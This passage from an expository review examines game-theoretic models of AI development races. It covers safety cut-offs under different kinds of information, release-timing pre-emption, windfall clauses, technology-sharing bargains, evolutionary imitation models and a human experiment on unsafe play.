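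This is not an equilibrium, because with the second team at 0.9, the leader could lower its own safety to just under 1 and be in front again. The second team would then lower its safety slightly, and the two would keep taking turns until the leader reached 0.2, where overtaking is no longer worth it to the second team.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a sequence like this as one way teams might arrive at the equilibrium, and call it a ratchet. But the sequence isn't part of the model, in which teams choose once. They note in a footnote that "one could have a dynamic process to determine the outcome" instead of the jump to equilibrium. Such a process could change the result considerably. If each step took a year and the technology arrived in three, the teams might still be far from the equilibrium. If one team could bind itself to a safety standard, the teams might never start cutting safety.

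Nash equilibrium alone doesn't single out Δ/e either, at least when enmity is below 1 and ties go to the leader. In the same example, safety levels of 0.15 for the leader and 0.05 for the second team are also an equilibrium. The leader would lose if it were any safer. The second team is content to lose and would regret winning at 0.05, much like the rival in the first section whose threat to race was empty. Δ/e is the safest of these equilibria, so the public-information risks in the table are the lowest consistent with Nash play.

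### More competitors

With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and the top two are usually closer together. At e = 1 and µ = 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 25% to 70% when capabilities are unknown, from 50% to 75% when they are private, and from 52% to 75% when they are public.

Under private information, too, adding teams can lower the risk in some cases. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams up on this basis, since the divided teams would have to forget what they knew about each other. They favour encouraging groups to merge.

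More recent work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they hold the industry's total resources fixed and show that fragmentation shifts those resources toward speed. In the 2013 model, each new team brings its own capability, so a reader can't tell how much of the added danger comes from division and how much from having more contestants.

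### When luck can decide the race

In the 2013 model, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. Theirs is the published version of the 2022 draft, rewritten around states competing for a dangerous military technology. They keep the same capabilities, the same choice of safety and the same enmity, but limit the race to two states and let luck play a part. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

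1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m measures the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, a coin toss decides the winner. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one. In the public case, it leads to the Δ/e equilibrium, which is some support for choosing that equilibrium over the others.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the new technology is the next version of an existing one.

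The effect is clearest when two states are equally capable and know it. In the 2013 model their margin is zero, so they take no precautions. If luck also affects who wins, each state weighs the safety it gives up against a modest gain in its odds of winning, and equilibrium safety is s = 2/(me). With an enmity of 0.9, safety is 22% at m = 10 and 44% at m = 5, and it reaches 100% when m falls to about 2.2. The race to the bottom between equals, which accounts for most of the danger in the public case, is therefore quite sensitive to the assumption that a tiny lead is enough to win.

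When states can't see how strong their rivals are, they are slower to stop gambling as the returns to it fall. A weak state doesn't know whether it is hopelessly behind or facing another weak state, so it keeps gambling. A less decisive race also lets weak states, which have poor safety, win more often.

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated this race with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public information was riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. Private information was riskier below that level, and both risks disappeared as m approached zero. So in this example, knowing a rival's capability no longer makes the race more dangerous once luck matters enough.

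At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time, so luck matters a lot in a close race. But if two states are equally capable and one takes every precaution while the other takes none, the reckless one wins more than 99% of the time. The 2013 result can therefore reverse even in a race where total recklessness nearly guarantees victory.

In the original 2013 model, the simulated values of µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9 also give a risk of about 49.5% with either kind of information. The extra danger from public information above m = 6 must therefore shrink to almost nothing as the race becomes perfectly decisive. With a larger µ it would persist, as in the example with µ = 10. The crossing point of 6 is specific to the numbers chosen, and the article's general proposition is only that the comparison depends on m.

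Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that states that know no one's capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. Their 2022 draft also included a proposition that this ignorance is never riskier than public information, but in the published article they observe only that this holds in much of the parameter space. Few policies could make use of such ignorance, because it is hard to keep developers from knowing their own capabilities.

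Real developers fall somewhere between the private and public cases. One of Fudenberg and Koh's models describes such a case, in which a firm sees its rival's internal capabilities only after a lag.

### Do historical races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, sorted by whether capabilities were public and whether the laggard was far behind.

The missile race of the 1950s is the most instructive example. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would believe it was behind and give way. He didn't back the boast with evidence, so the Americans had to guess. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States built up fast. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. In the model's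 terms, a state that believed it was weak and couldn't verify its rival's strength took risks it might have avoided with better information.

Their example of a large and visible gap is nuclear non-proliferation, where most states that know they are far behind don't try to race. They use the space race after Sputnik as an example of a small and visible gap, and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not set off a race, as an example of a small and hidden one.

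The cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. States in the model know the true range of capabilities their rivals might have and lack only the exact value, whereas the American estimate of Soviet missiles was badly wrong. It is hard to say how much of the build-up came from secrecy and how much from error. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the space race probably carried less overall risk than many other technology races, which makes it an awkward example of a dangerous race.

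They also trace rising decisiveness in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb required, and American spending rose sharply. But the United States had entered the war in the meantime, which must have raised enmity as well, so the effects of decisiveness and enmity can't be separated in this case.

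The danger in the model depends on how decisive the states believe the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that exaggerated talk of fast and certain progress can itself add to the danger, because it persuades states that cutting corners on safety will win the race.

### Losers can cause disasters too

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. This suits a technology where each test carries some risk, or where the runner-up's system is nearly as powerful as the winner's.

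States choose less safety when the risk of disaster depends on both states' safety instead of only the winner's. With enmity at 0.9, µ at 1.44, capabilities unknown and a perfectly decisive race, each state chooses a safety of 0.8 when only the winner's counts. If both count equally, each chooses 0.44, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%. A state's precautions still slow only that state, but part of their benefit now goes to making its rival's victory safer. When capabilities are known, counting the loser's safety also adds risk because the loser tends to be the less capable state and therefore often the less careful one.

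This matters for frontier AI, where several companies have systems of similar strength. If an accident at the third-placed company would be about as bad as one at the first, the 2013 formulas underestimate the danger for given values of µ and e.

States can also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear it more than autocracies. They find that a state that fears disaster chooses less safety when facing a less fearful rival than when facing one like itself.

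A wide gap between the competitors lowers risk in the public case of the 2013 model, but not in every model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable waits to deploy one until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

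### Racing or pausing in the same framework

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adapts the framework to the debate about a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states with different capabilities each choose between only two safety levels, 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing. The 0.85 represents a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. As in the previous model, luck plays a part in who wins.

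They find four kinds of situation. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If the harm would be small enough compared with the advantage of winning, both race, and this is most likely when they are close in capability. Between these extremes, the states play an assurance game. In the fourth situation, the stronger state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker one races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

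Roussel and colleagues attribute the two new situations, the assurance game and the lopsided one, partly to letting catastrophe be worse than geopolitical defeat. But the 2013 payoffs already allow that, since low enmity means a team considers disaster much worse than a rival's victory. The restriction to two safety levels seems to matter more. When teams can adjust safety by small amounts, each can slightly undercut the other, and repeated undercutting drives safety down. A state that must either pause completely or accept a 15% risk cannot make such small cuts.

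How well this fits depends on whether governments choose in this all-or-nothing way, as Roussel and colleagues say they do. The fixed 15% also means that competition can't push safety lower, which was the main danger in the original model. A state that "pauses" here can still win, so pausing is closer to developing with full precautions than to stopping work.

### Lowering the stake in winning

Enmity is probably the easiest quantity in the 2013 formulas to change by agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention joint projects and shared technology as ways to reduce it. Another proposal is the windfall clause, under which AI firms promise in advance to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a clause to the 2013 model.

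Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how firms feel about where the money goes, on the same scale as enmity. At d = 0 a donated dollar is as good as a dollar of profit, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The clause then multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's margin is 0.2, so the leader's safety is 0.4 without a clause. If d is 0.2 and firms pledge half the prize, enmity falls to 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. A pledge of about 65% brings full safety. The leader then gives up most of its profits, but its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87 because it no longer risks disaster and values the causes it supports fairly highly.

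Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from such a clause in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. A leader that is already fully safe gains nothing from one, so the best time to sign may be before anyone knows who will lead. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no firm gives up its advantage alone.

Enforcement is harder because a firm that wins this kind of race might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. If its rivals expect that, enmity never falls. Bova and colleagues argue that firms have so much to gain that they have good reason to look for credible ways to commit, but the model assumes that they find one.

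The effect of a clause also depends on how much luck there is in the race. If two firms are exactly level and the slightest lead decides the race, a clause has no effect unless the firms pledge the entire prize, because a margin of zero divided by any positive enmity is still zero. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, equal competitors choose s = 2/(me), so halving enmity doubles safety, up to full safety.

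## Choosing when to release: timing games

In the 2013 model and its successors, each team picks a safety level and the race then ends immediately. A company with a working system can also make it safer by holding it back for more testing, at the risk that a rival releases first. Timing games model this decision by letting each company choose when to release.

Suppose a release is worth V to the company if the system is safe and nothing if it isn't. The probability p(t) that it is safe rises with testing. If a rival releases first, the company gets F instead. Let h(t) be the daily hazard rate of the rival's release. One more day of waiting adds p′(t)V in safety, but brings a chance h(t) of losing p(t)V − F. At the best date the two are equal:

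p′(t)V = h(t)[p(t)V − F].

If V is 100, p is 0.9 and F is 30, being overtaken lowers the company's expected payoff by 60. If the daily chance of being overtaken, h, is 1%, waiting a day lowers the payoff by 0.6 on average, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the system at least 0.6 percentage points more likely to be safe. If h is 3%, the increase must be at least 1.8 points. The company has to guess h, and its rival has the same problem. If the company knew the rival's exact release date, it might do best to release just before then, which economists call pre-emption.

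### Two firms and a first-mover advantage

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) builds a continuous-time model of pre-emption between two AI firms. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi labels it preliminary and incomplete.

Both firms start development at time 0, and the quality of their systems rises with development time at a diminishing rate. In Qi's worked example, quality is q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt). The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the second gets 1 − α. If they release together, they split the market equally. A firm's profit is its system's quality times its market share, discounted at rate r. Releasing a system of quality q also causes social harm of (1 − q)², which the firms ignore. They delay release to improve the product, and waiting improves safety only because the model ties safety to quality.

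A firm with no rival releases when quality stops growing faster than the discount rate, at

t_M = (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r).

With two firms, the second to release has no rival left to pre-empt, so it also waits until t_M. Early on, systems are so poor that releasing second at t_M is more profitable than releasing first. Qi's equilibrium date, t*, is when leading and following become equally profitable. After t*, each firm would rather lead, so neither can safely wait past it.

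The table uses Qi's values of α = 0.7, γ = 1 and r = 0.1, with harm and consumer value weighted equally. Qi chose these numbers for illustration and did not calibrate them to data, so the time units cannot be converted to months or years.

| Both firms release at | Date | Quality, as share of maximum | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pre-emption date, t* | 0.38 | 32% | −0.587 |
| The pre-emption date with a tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.109 |
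| The date a lone firm would choose, t_M | 2.40 | 91% | 0.702 |
| The socially best date | 2.64 | 93% | 0.705 |

Almost the whole loss comes from pre-emption. A lone firm that did not care about harm would still release close to the best date, because it wants a good product. This result assumes that quality and safety rise together, and would not hold for a system that became more dangerous as it became more useful.

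Even a slight advantage to being first makes firms release much earlier. By Qi's formula, a 51% share for the leader brings t* forward from 2.40 to about 1.67, and a 90% share brings it to 0.08. If the leader keeps 70% and the other firms split the rest, adding a third firm moves t* from 0.38 to 0.17. Qi concludes that a concentrated industry is safer, but this comparison holds the leader's share fixed, and a leader might well keep less of the market when it has more competitors.

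Qi's claim that both firms release at t* = 0.38 conflicts with the model's own payoffs. Each firm gets 0.153 if they release together at that time, but a firm that lets its rival release first and follows at 2.40 gets 0.215. The payoffs instead point to one firm releasing at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. Qi's formula then gives a welfare loss from competition of about 0.06, roughly half the loss in the table. The model also doesn't support Qi's prediction that rivals will release almost simultaneously, for which the paper cites four frontier releases clustered in November 2025.

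Qi claims that a compulsory wait between announcing a model and releasing it would backfire, because firms would stop improving the model once they announced it and would announce earlier to keep their place in the queue. The algebra in the paper's appendix doesn't support this. A fixed wait reduces the leader's and the follower's profits by the same proportion, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Each firm would still announce at t* and would release the same system later. A minimum quality standard does work in the model, because no firm can gain by hurrying if it may not release before time 2.64.

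### When uncertainty makes rivals wait

In Qi's model, firms know exactly how good their systems will be at every date. Uncertainty would give them another reason to wait. Real-option theory treats the opportunity to make an irreversible investment like a financial option, which its owner can use now or keep for later. Suppose a project costs 100 and next year will turn out to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal chances. Investing today yields an average profit of 10. A firm that waits can choose to invest only if the project turns out to be worth 160, which yields an average profit of 30.

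Waiting is worth less if a rival might take the whole market in the meantime. In this example, the firm should invest today if it thinks the chance of losing the market is above two thirds. More uncertainty about the value makes the firm more willing to wait. If the two possible values are instead 210 and 10, which have the same average, waiting is worth 55, and the firm should wait unless the chance of losing the market is above 82%.

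*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms that could each start research towards a winner-takes-all patent whose value fluctuates. For some parameter values, one firm pre-empts the other and competition erodes the value of waiting. For others, both firms wait even longer than a lone firm would, because each fears that starting will set off a patent race.

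### Racing despite a shared catastrophe

This theory might lead us to expect patience in AI development, which is highly uncertain. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks why the United States and China seem to be racing anyway. He answers that a firm in an ordinary research race can avoid a costly mistake by waiting, but a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

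In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that its goals are compatible with human welfare, and the state gains V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so the advantage of being first is πV − I and does not depend on D. With π = 0.5, V = 100 and I = 10, the advantage is 40.

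| | D = 200 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −60 | −160 |
| Rival deploys first | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of being first | 40 | 40 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of V in which a state expects to lose by deploying but would still rather deploy than be beaten. The region widens as D rises, running from 20 to 220 when D is 200 and from 20 to 420 when D is 400. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back avoids the disaster as long as its rival does not strike, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

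A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of alignment at 50% and its rival's at 48%, then with D at 200 it will deploy once V reaches 12 instead of 20, and with D at 400 it will deploy once V reaches 4. The most worried state may therefore be the most eager to deploy first, if it also trusts its own precautions more than its rival's.

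D cancels in Tan's analysis because the state compares deploying now with the rival deploying now. If the state instead compares deploying today with deploying tomorrow, D affects the gain from another day of safety work. In the example, with a 1% daily chance that the rival deploys, an extra day is worthwhile if it raises π by at least 0.13 percentage points when D is 200, and by at least 0.08 points when D is 400. The state therefore waits longer when the catastrophe is larger. D drops out only when the rival is certain to deploy immediately and with the same risk.

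The last row of the table shows that if the rival is going to wait, a state gets 0 by waiting and −60 by deploying, so mutual waiting is also an equilibrium of the one-off decision. If each state has an even chance of being first when both try to deploy, a state should wait when it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to wait. With D at 400, this threshold falls to 11%. This is an assurance game, and a bigger catastrophe makes restraint easier, as it does in the models by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues.

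That restraint may not last, though. If both states expect deployment to become profitable on a known future date, each will want to deploy just before the other, then just before that, and so on back towards the present. An agreement to wait would also have to cover that future date.

Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they model the decision before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. His result depends largely on this assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes it, arguing that no actor is guaranteed to race and that a state which holds back makes its rivals substantially less likely to race. Tan also derives his thresholds from payoffs at a single moment and leaves the option value of waiting to future research. His paper therefore explains how states could race despite uncertainty, but does not show that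 waiting has lost its value.

Tan's proposed remedies change how deploying first compares with deploying second. A regulator could make a state post a bond that it would forfeit for deploying without a safety certificate. To match the full social cost, the bond would have to be 2D, which Tan concedes nobody could post. In the example with D at 200, sharing the prize would work if the second state received about 48% of it. Monitoring would let a leader take its time while no rival was close, but a laggard that saw the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

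### Waiting in order to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives each side a specific reason to wait. Two states advance through three levels of knowledge, with a fixed chance of moving up each round. At level 3, a state can deploy safely and win. Below that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives both −1.

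Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth −e/2. If one deploys the weaker version instead, let a be the probability that this ends the race, by victory or disaster, and δ the probability of disaster alone. The state gains ae/2 by escaping the chance of a later defeat, and loses δ. It deploys when

ae > 2δ.

When *a* is 0.5, the state will accept any risk of disaster below 15% if enmity is 0.6, but only risks below 5% if enmity is 0.2.

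A lagging state at level 1 can expect less from waiting, but it can deploy only a basic version that it barely understands. If enmity is high and this version works fairly well, the laggard risks deploying it, and the race becomes safer once the laggard catches up. Otherwise the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

Making a technology safer can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state leads by a level, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version carries a 16% risk, both states always deploy it, and the race ends in disaster about 17% of the time. If the most powerful version carries a 21% risk, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait unless the laggard catches up at level 2, in which case both deploy the weaker version.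 The overall risk is then about 4%. Safety research that cut the most powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make disaster about four times as likely. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, which they may not manage.

### Sharing technology so that a rival holds back

The leader in that model can only wait or deploy. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, lets the leader offer the laggard something for staying out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

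Two states fund research that sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which brings lasting benefit to its owner and does lasting harm to the other state. The two can agree to a bargain in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

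The leader shares only because the laggard threatens to resume racing. Resuming is again off-path behaviour, so the laggard never carries out the threat. The threat works because players can respond to past conduct, and the Markov restriction used in *Safety Not Guaranteed* would rule it out.

When even a distant laggard would find research worthwhile, the bargain usually holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In the main example, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. Stafford and Trager identify four conditions for this result: frequent discoveries, moderate everyday benefits from AI, a low chance that any one discovery is transformative, and high stakes in getting transformative AI first. High stakes help because they keep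 the leader worried about a laggard that is further behind. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the example, the leader would not share at any gap.

Outside that range, the outcome depends mainly on how valuable everyday advances are. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a deal. If they are worth a lot, no deal can stop it from racing.

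Sharing technology can persuade a laggard to stop racing where paying cash would fail. Under a cash deal, the laggard falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and would resume racing before then, so the leader has no reason to start paying. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat. In other cases, only cash works.

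The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. It can hold even if the laggard could do research in secret, provided that transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very damaging. It can also hold when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, if the leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may have nothing to hand over on a scheduled date, and the deal then collapses even though nobody cheated.

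Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Several countries capable of building a bomb within a decade objected, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. This fits the model's prediction that a leader shares when laggards are close enough to worry it. But those countries also received security guarantees, so we can't tell how much the technology contributed to the agreement, and some studies have found that civilian assistance made countries more likely to pursue weapons. The case also differs from the model because the nuclear powers already had the bomb, whereas the laggard in the model has to let its rival reach transformative AI first and trust the deal until then.

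## Players who imitate, err or react: evolutionary models and experiments

The developers in the models above work out their best response to every rival, including to moves that nobody has made. Real companies may instead copy whoever seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how traits spread, models this kind of copying. Each player follows a fixed rule, and successful rules spread by imitation.

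### A race played round by round

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues model AI development as a race between two companies over many rounds. In each round, a company plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing safe costs c. Playing unsafe costs nothing and multiplies the company's speed by s. The companies split a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, B. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a company earns the following in each round, before any prize or penalty.

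| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

An unsafe company faces two risks. In each round, others may discover that it is unsafe, in which case it earns nothing from the market that round and a safe rival takes the whole market. A company that is unsafe throughout also has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained, and a company that is unsafe half the time has half that probability. In the main version of the model, the disaster hurts only the company that caused it.

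Han and colleagues allow three strategies. "Always safe" and "always unsafe" companies behave the same way whatever their rival does, so an "always unsafe" company resembles the rival that never stops in *Racing to Ruin*. A "conditionally safe" company plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

The model has a population of 100 companies that race one another in pairs. From time to time, a company compares its average payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

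1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

β measures how strongly success guides imitation. At β = 0, a company copies another with a probability of 50%, whatever the two earn. At β = 0.1, it copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns 10 less with a probability of 27%. Companies also occasionally try a strategy at random. They never forecast a rival's reply or consider whether a strategy would still do well if everyone adopted it.

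To see which strategy prevails, Han and colleagues compare how easily a single unsafe company's strategy takes over a safe population with how easily the reverse happens. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy has the advantage, meaning the one that earns more on average when half of its rivals are safe and half are unsafe.

### Which races call for regulation

In a short race, the prize matters far more than revenue along the way. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so finishing sooner makes the prize worth more per round. If the prize per round of a safe race is 1, two safe companies get 1/2 each and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)s/2 each. An unsafe company racing a safe one gets (1 − p)s, and the safe one gets nothing.

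Both companies are therefore better off safe when 1/2 is larger than (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation favours safety when 1/2 + 0 is larger than (1 − p)(s + s/2), which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, imitation leads companies to play unsafe even though they would all do better if they all played safe. Han and colleagues call for regulation in this range.

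In a long race, the prize is too remote to matter and companies depend on their revenue. If nobody detects unsafe work, mutual safety is better for the companies only when p is above 50%, because safety costs them money in every round. But conditionally safe companies have the advantage over unsafe ones whenever p is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, companies tend to be more careful than is good for their profits, and Han and colleagues argue for encouraging risk-taking.

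| Race | Disaster risk | Imitation favours | Companies earn most if all are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Short | 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Short | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |
| Long, no detection | Below 25% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Long, no detection | 25% to 50% | Conditionally safe | Unsafe |
| Long, no detection | Above 50% | Conditionally safe | Safe |

Detection matters a lot in a long race. If unsafe companies have a 50% chance of being caught each round, always-safe companies have the advantage over them at any level of disaster risk. In a short race, detection barely matters because a few rounds of lost revenue are small compared with the prize. Han and colleagues find that this holds even when a company loses its revenue for many rounds after being caught. A regulator in a short race would presumably have to threaten to take away the prize itself.

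More competitors widen the range in which regulation helps. With five teams in a short race, the lower threshold stays at 33%, but the upper one rises from 78% to 94% because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins.

Two of the model's assumptions make regulation look less useful than it might be. First, the model defines "social welfare" as the companies' average payoff. Even in a version where the disaster is shared, it harms only the companies in the race, so the conclusion that a 30% risk of disaster is acceptable ignores everyone else. Second, the model measures payoffs per round, which makes finishing 50% faster worth 50% more, as if the winner could immediately enter another race of equal value. If companies counted the prize only once, mutual safety would be better for them at any risk above zero, and regulation would help at any such risk up to 67%.

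### How imitation differs from best response

Nash equilibrium gives different thresholds for the same short race. Mutual safety is an equilibrium when (1 − p)s is less than 1/2, which requires a disaster risk p above 67% if s = 1.5. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium at any risk below 100%, because a safe company that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria above 67%, whereas imitation favours unsafe play up to 78% and safe play beyond it. At a risk of 70%, no company in a safe industry could gain by becoming unsafe alone, but random experiments and imitation would still make the industry unsafe most of the time.

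Unlike subgame perfection, imitation does not test off-path behaviour, meaning how companies would respond to moves that no one makes. In a population where everyone is playing safe, always-safe and conditionally safe companies behave identically and earn the same, so their numbers drift by chance. They differ only when an unsafe company appears. In a long race without detection and with a disaster risk between 25% and 64%, conditionally safe companies have the advantage over the unsafe company, but always-safe ones do not. An industry with a long record of safe conduct could therefore still be easy to disrupt, because the companies that would have responded in kind had gradually disappeared.

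### Unequal players

In the model by Han and colleagues, every company is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the companies on networks, so that each one races and imitates only its neighbours. The paper keeps only the two unconditional strategies.

The results hardly changed on a square grid, where every company has four neighbours. On scale-free networks, where a few companies have very many links and most have few, unsafe development became much less common in short races, including in much of the range where regulation had seemed necessary. A company's success in these simulations is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so well-connected companies (hubs) can earn the most and attract many imitators. Unsafe development probably became less common because a safe hub ends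 up surrounded by safe neighbours and prospers, while an unsafe hub soon has to race its own imitators.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the best-connected companies always develop safely. In short races, a small number of these companies greatly reduced unsafe development among the others. In long races, one such company among a thousand was usually enough to make all the others safe, if it was the one with the most connections. This happened even when the companies would have earned more by taking risks, so the intervention could also suppress useful innovation.

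The benefit of unequal connections almost disappears when the simulation divides each company's payoff by its number of links, so it depends on companies imitating whoever earns most in total rather than per market. The few frontier AI developers nearly all compete with one another, which is closer to the fully connected case, which lacks this benefit. The result seems more relevant to the wider industry, where a few large firms have many smaller competitors and partners.

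### What people did in the race

Simulations can't show whether people behave like this, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment with people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that 340 of the 471 recruits completed the experiment.

Each participant played a company racing against one other participant, with the round payoffs in the first table of this section. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the game lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

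A winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk.

Suppose players had to choose one plan for the whole game. With q for the maximum risk, their expected payoffs would be as follows.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
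|---|---|---|
| Player always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − q) | 68 × (1 − q) |

When q is below about 51.5%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, so mutual unsafe play is the only equilibrium. Above about 92.1%, safe play is always better. Between those values the game has two equilibria, one safe and one unsafe, as in an assurance game. The next table compares these predictions with the choices people made from the second round onward.

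| Maximum risk | Equilibria with two plans | Trust needed to play safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both unsafe | No amount is enough | 64% |
| 60% | Both safe, or both unsafe | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | Both safe, or both unsafe | 3% | 56% |

"Trust needed" is the lowest probability of facing a safe rival at which a player should be safe too.

Equilibrium describes these choices poorly. At a maximum risk of 10%, more than a third of choices were safe, although always playing unsafe was better for each player and for both together (61.2 each, compared with 59). Anyone who had roughly worked out the payoffs should have been far more willing to play safe at 90% than at 60%, because the trust a player needs in order to play safe falls from 68% to 3%. This holds even though the same two equilibria exist at both risk levels, which could be seen as a reason to expect similar behaviour.

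Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. The difference was only 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction. They also expected risk attitudes, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play, but they found that risk attitudes did not.

People in the 10% group acted unsafely more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence that risk matters, because Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. They found no significant difference between the risk levels in regressions that account for nationality and for paired players' influence on each other.

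The thresholds of 51.5% and 92.1% also depend on players having only two plans. When players can copy each other, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A player who is unsafe once and then safe beats an always-safe rival by half a step, and in a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, the winner's chance of a setback is only 10%. When Fernández Domingos and Han add two copying strategies, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe, the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90% is for both players to start safe and then copy.

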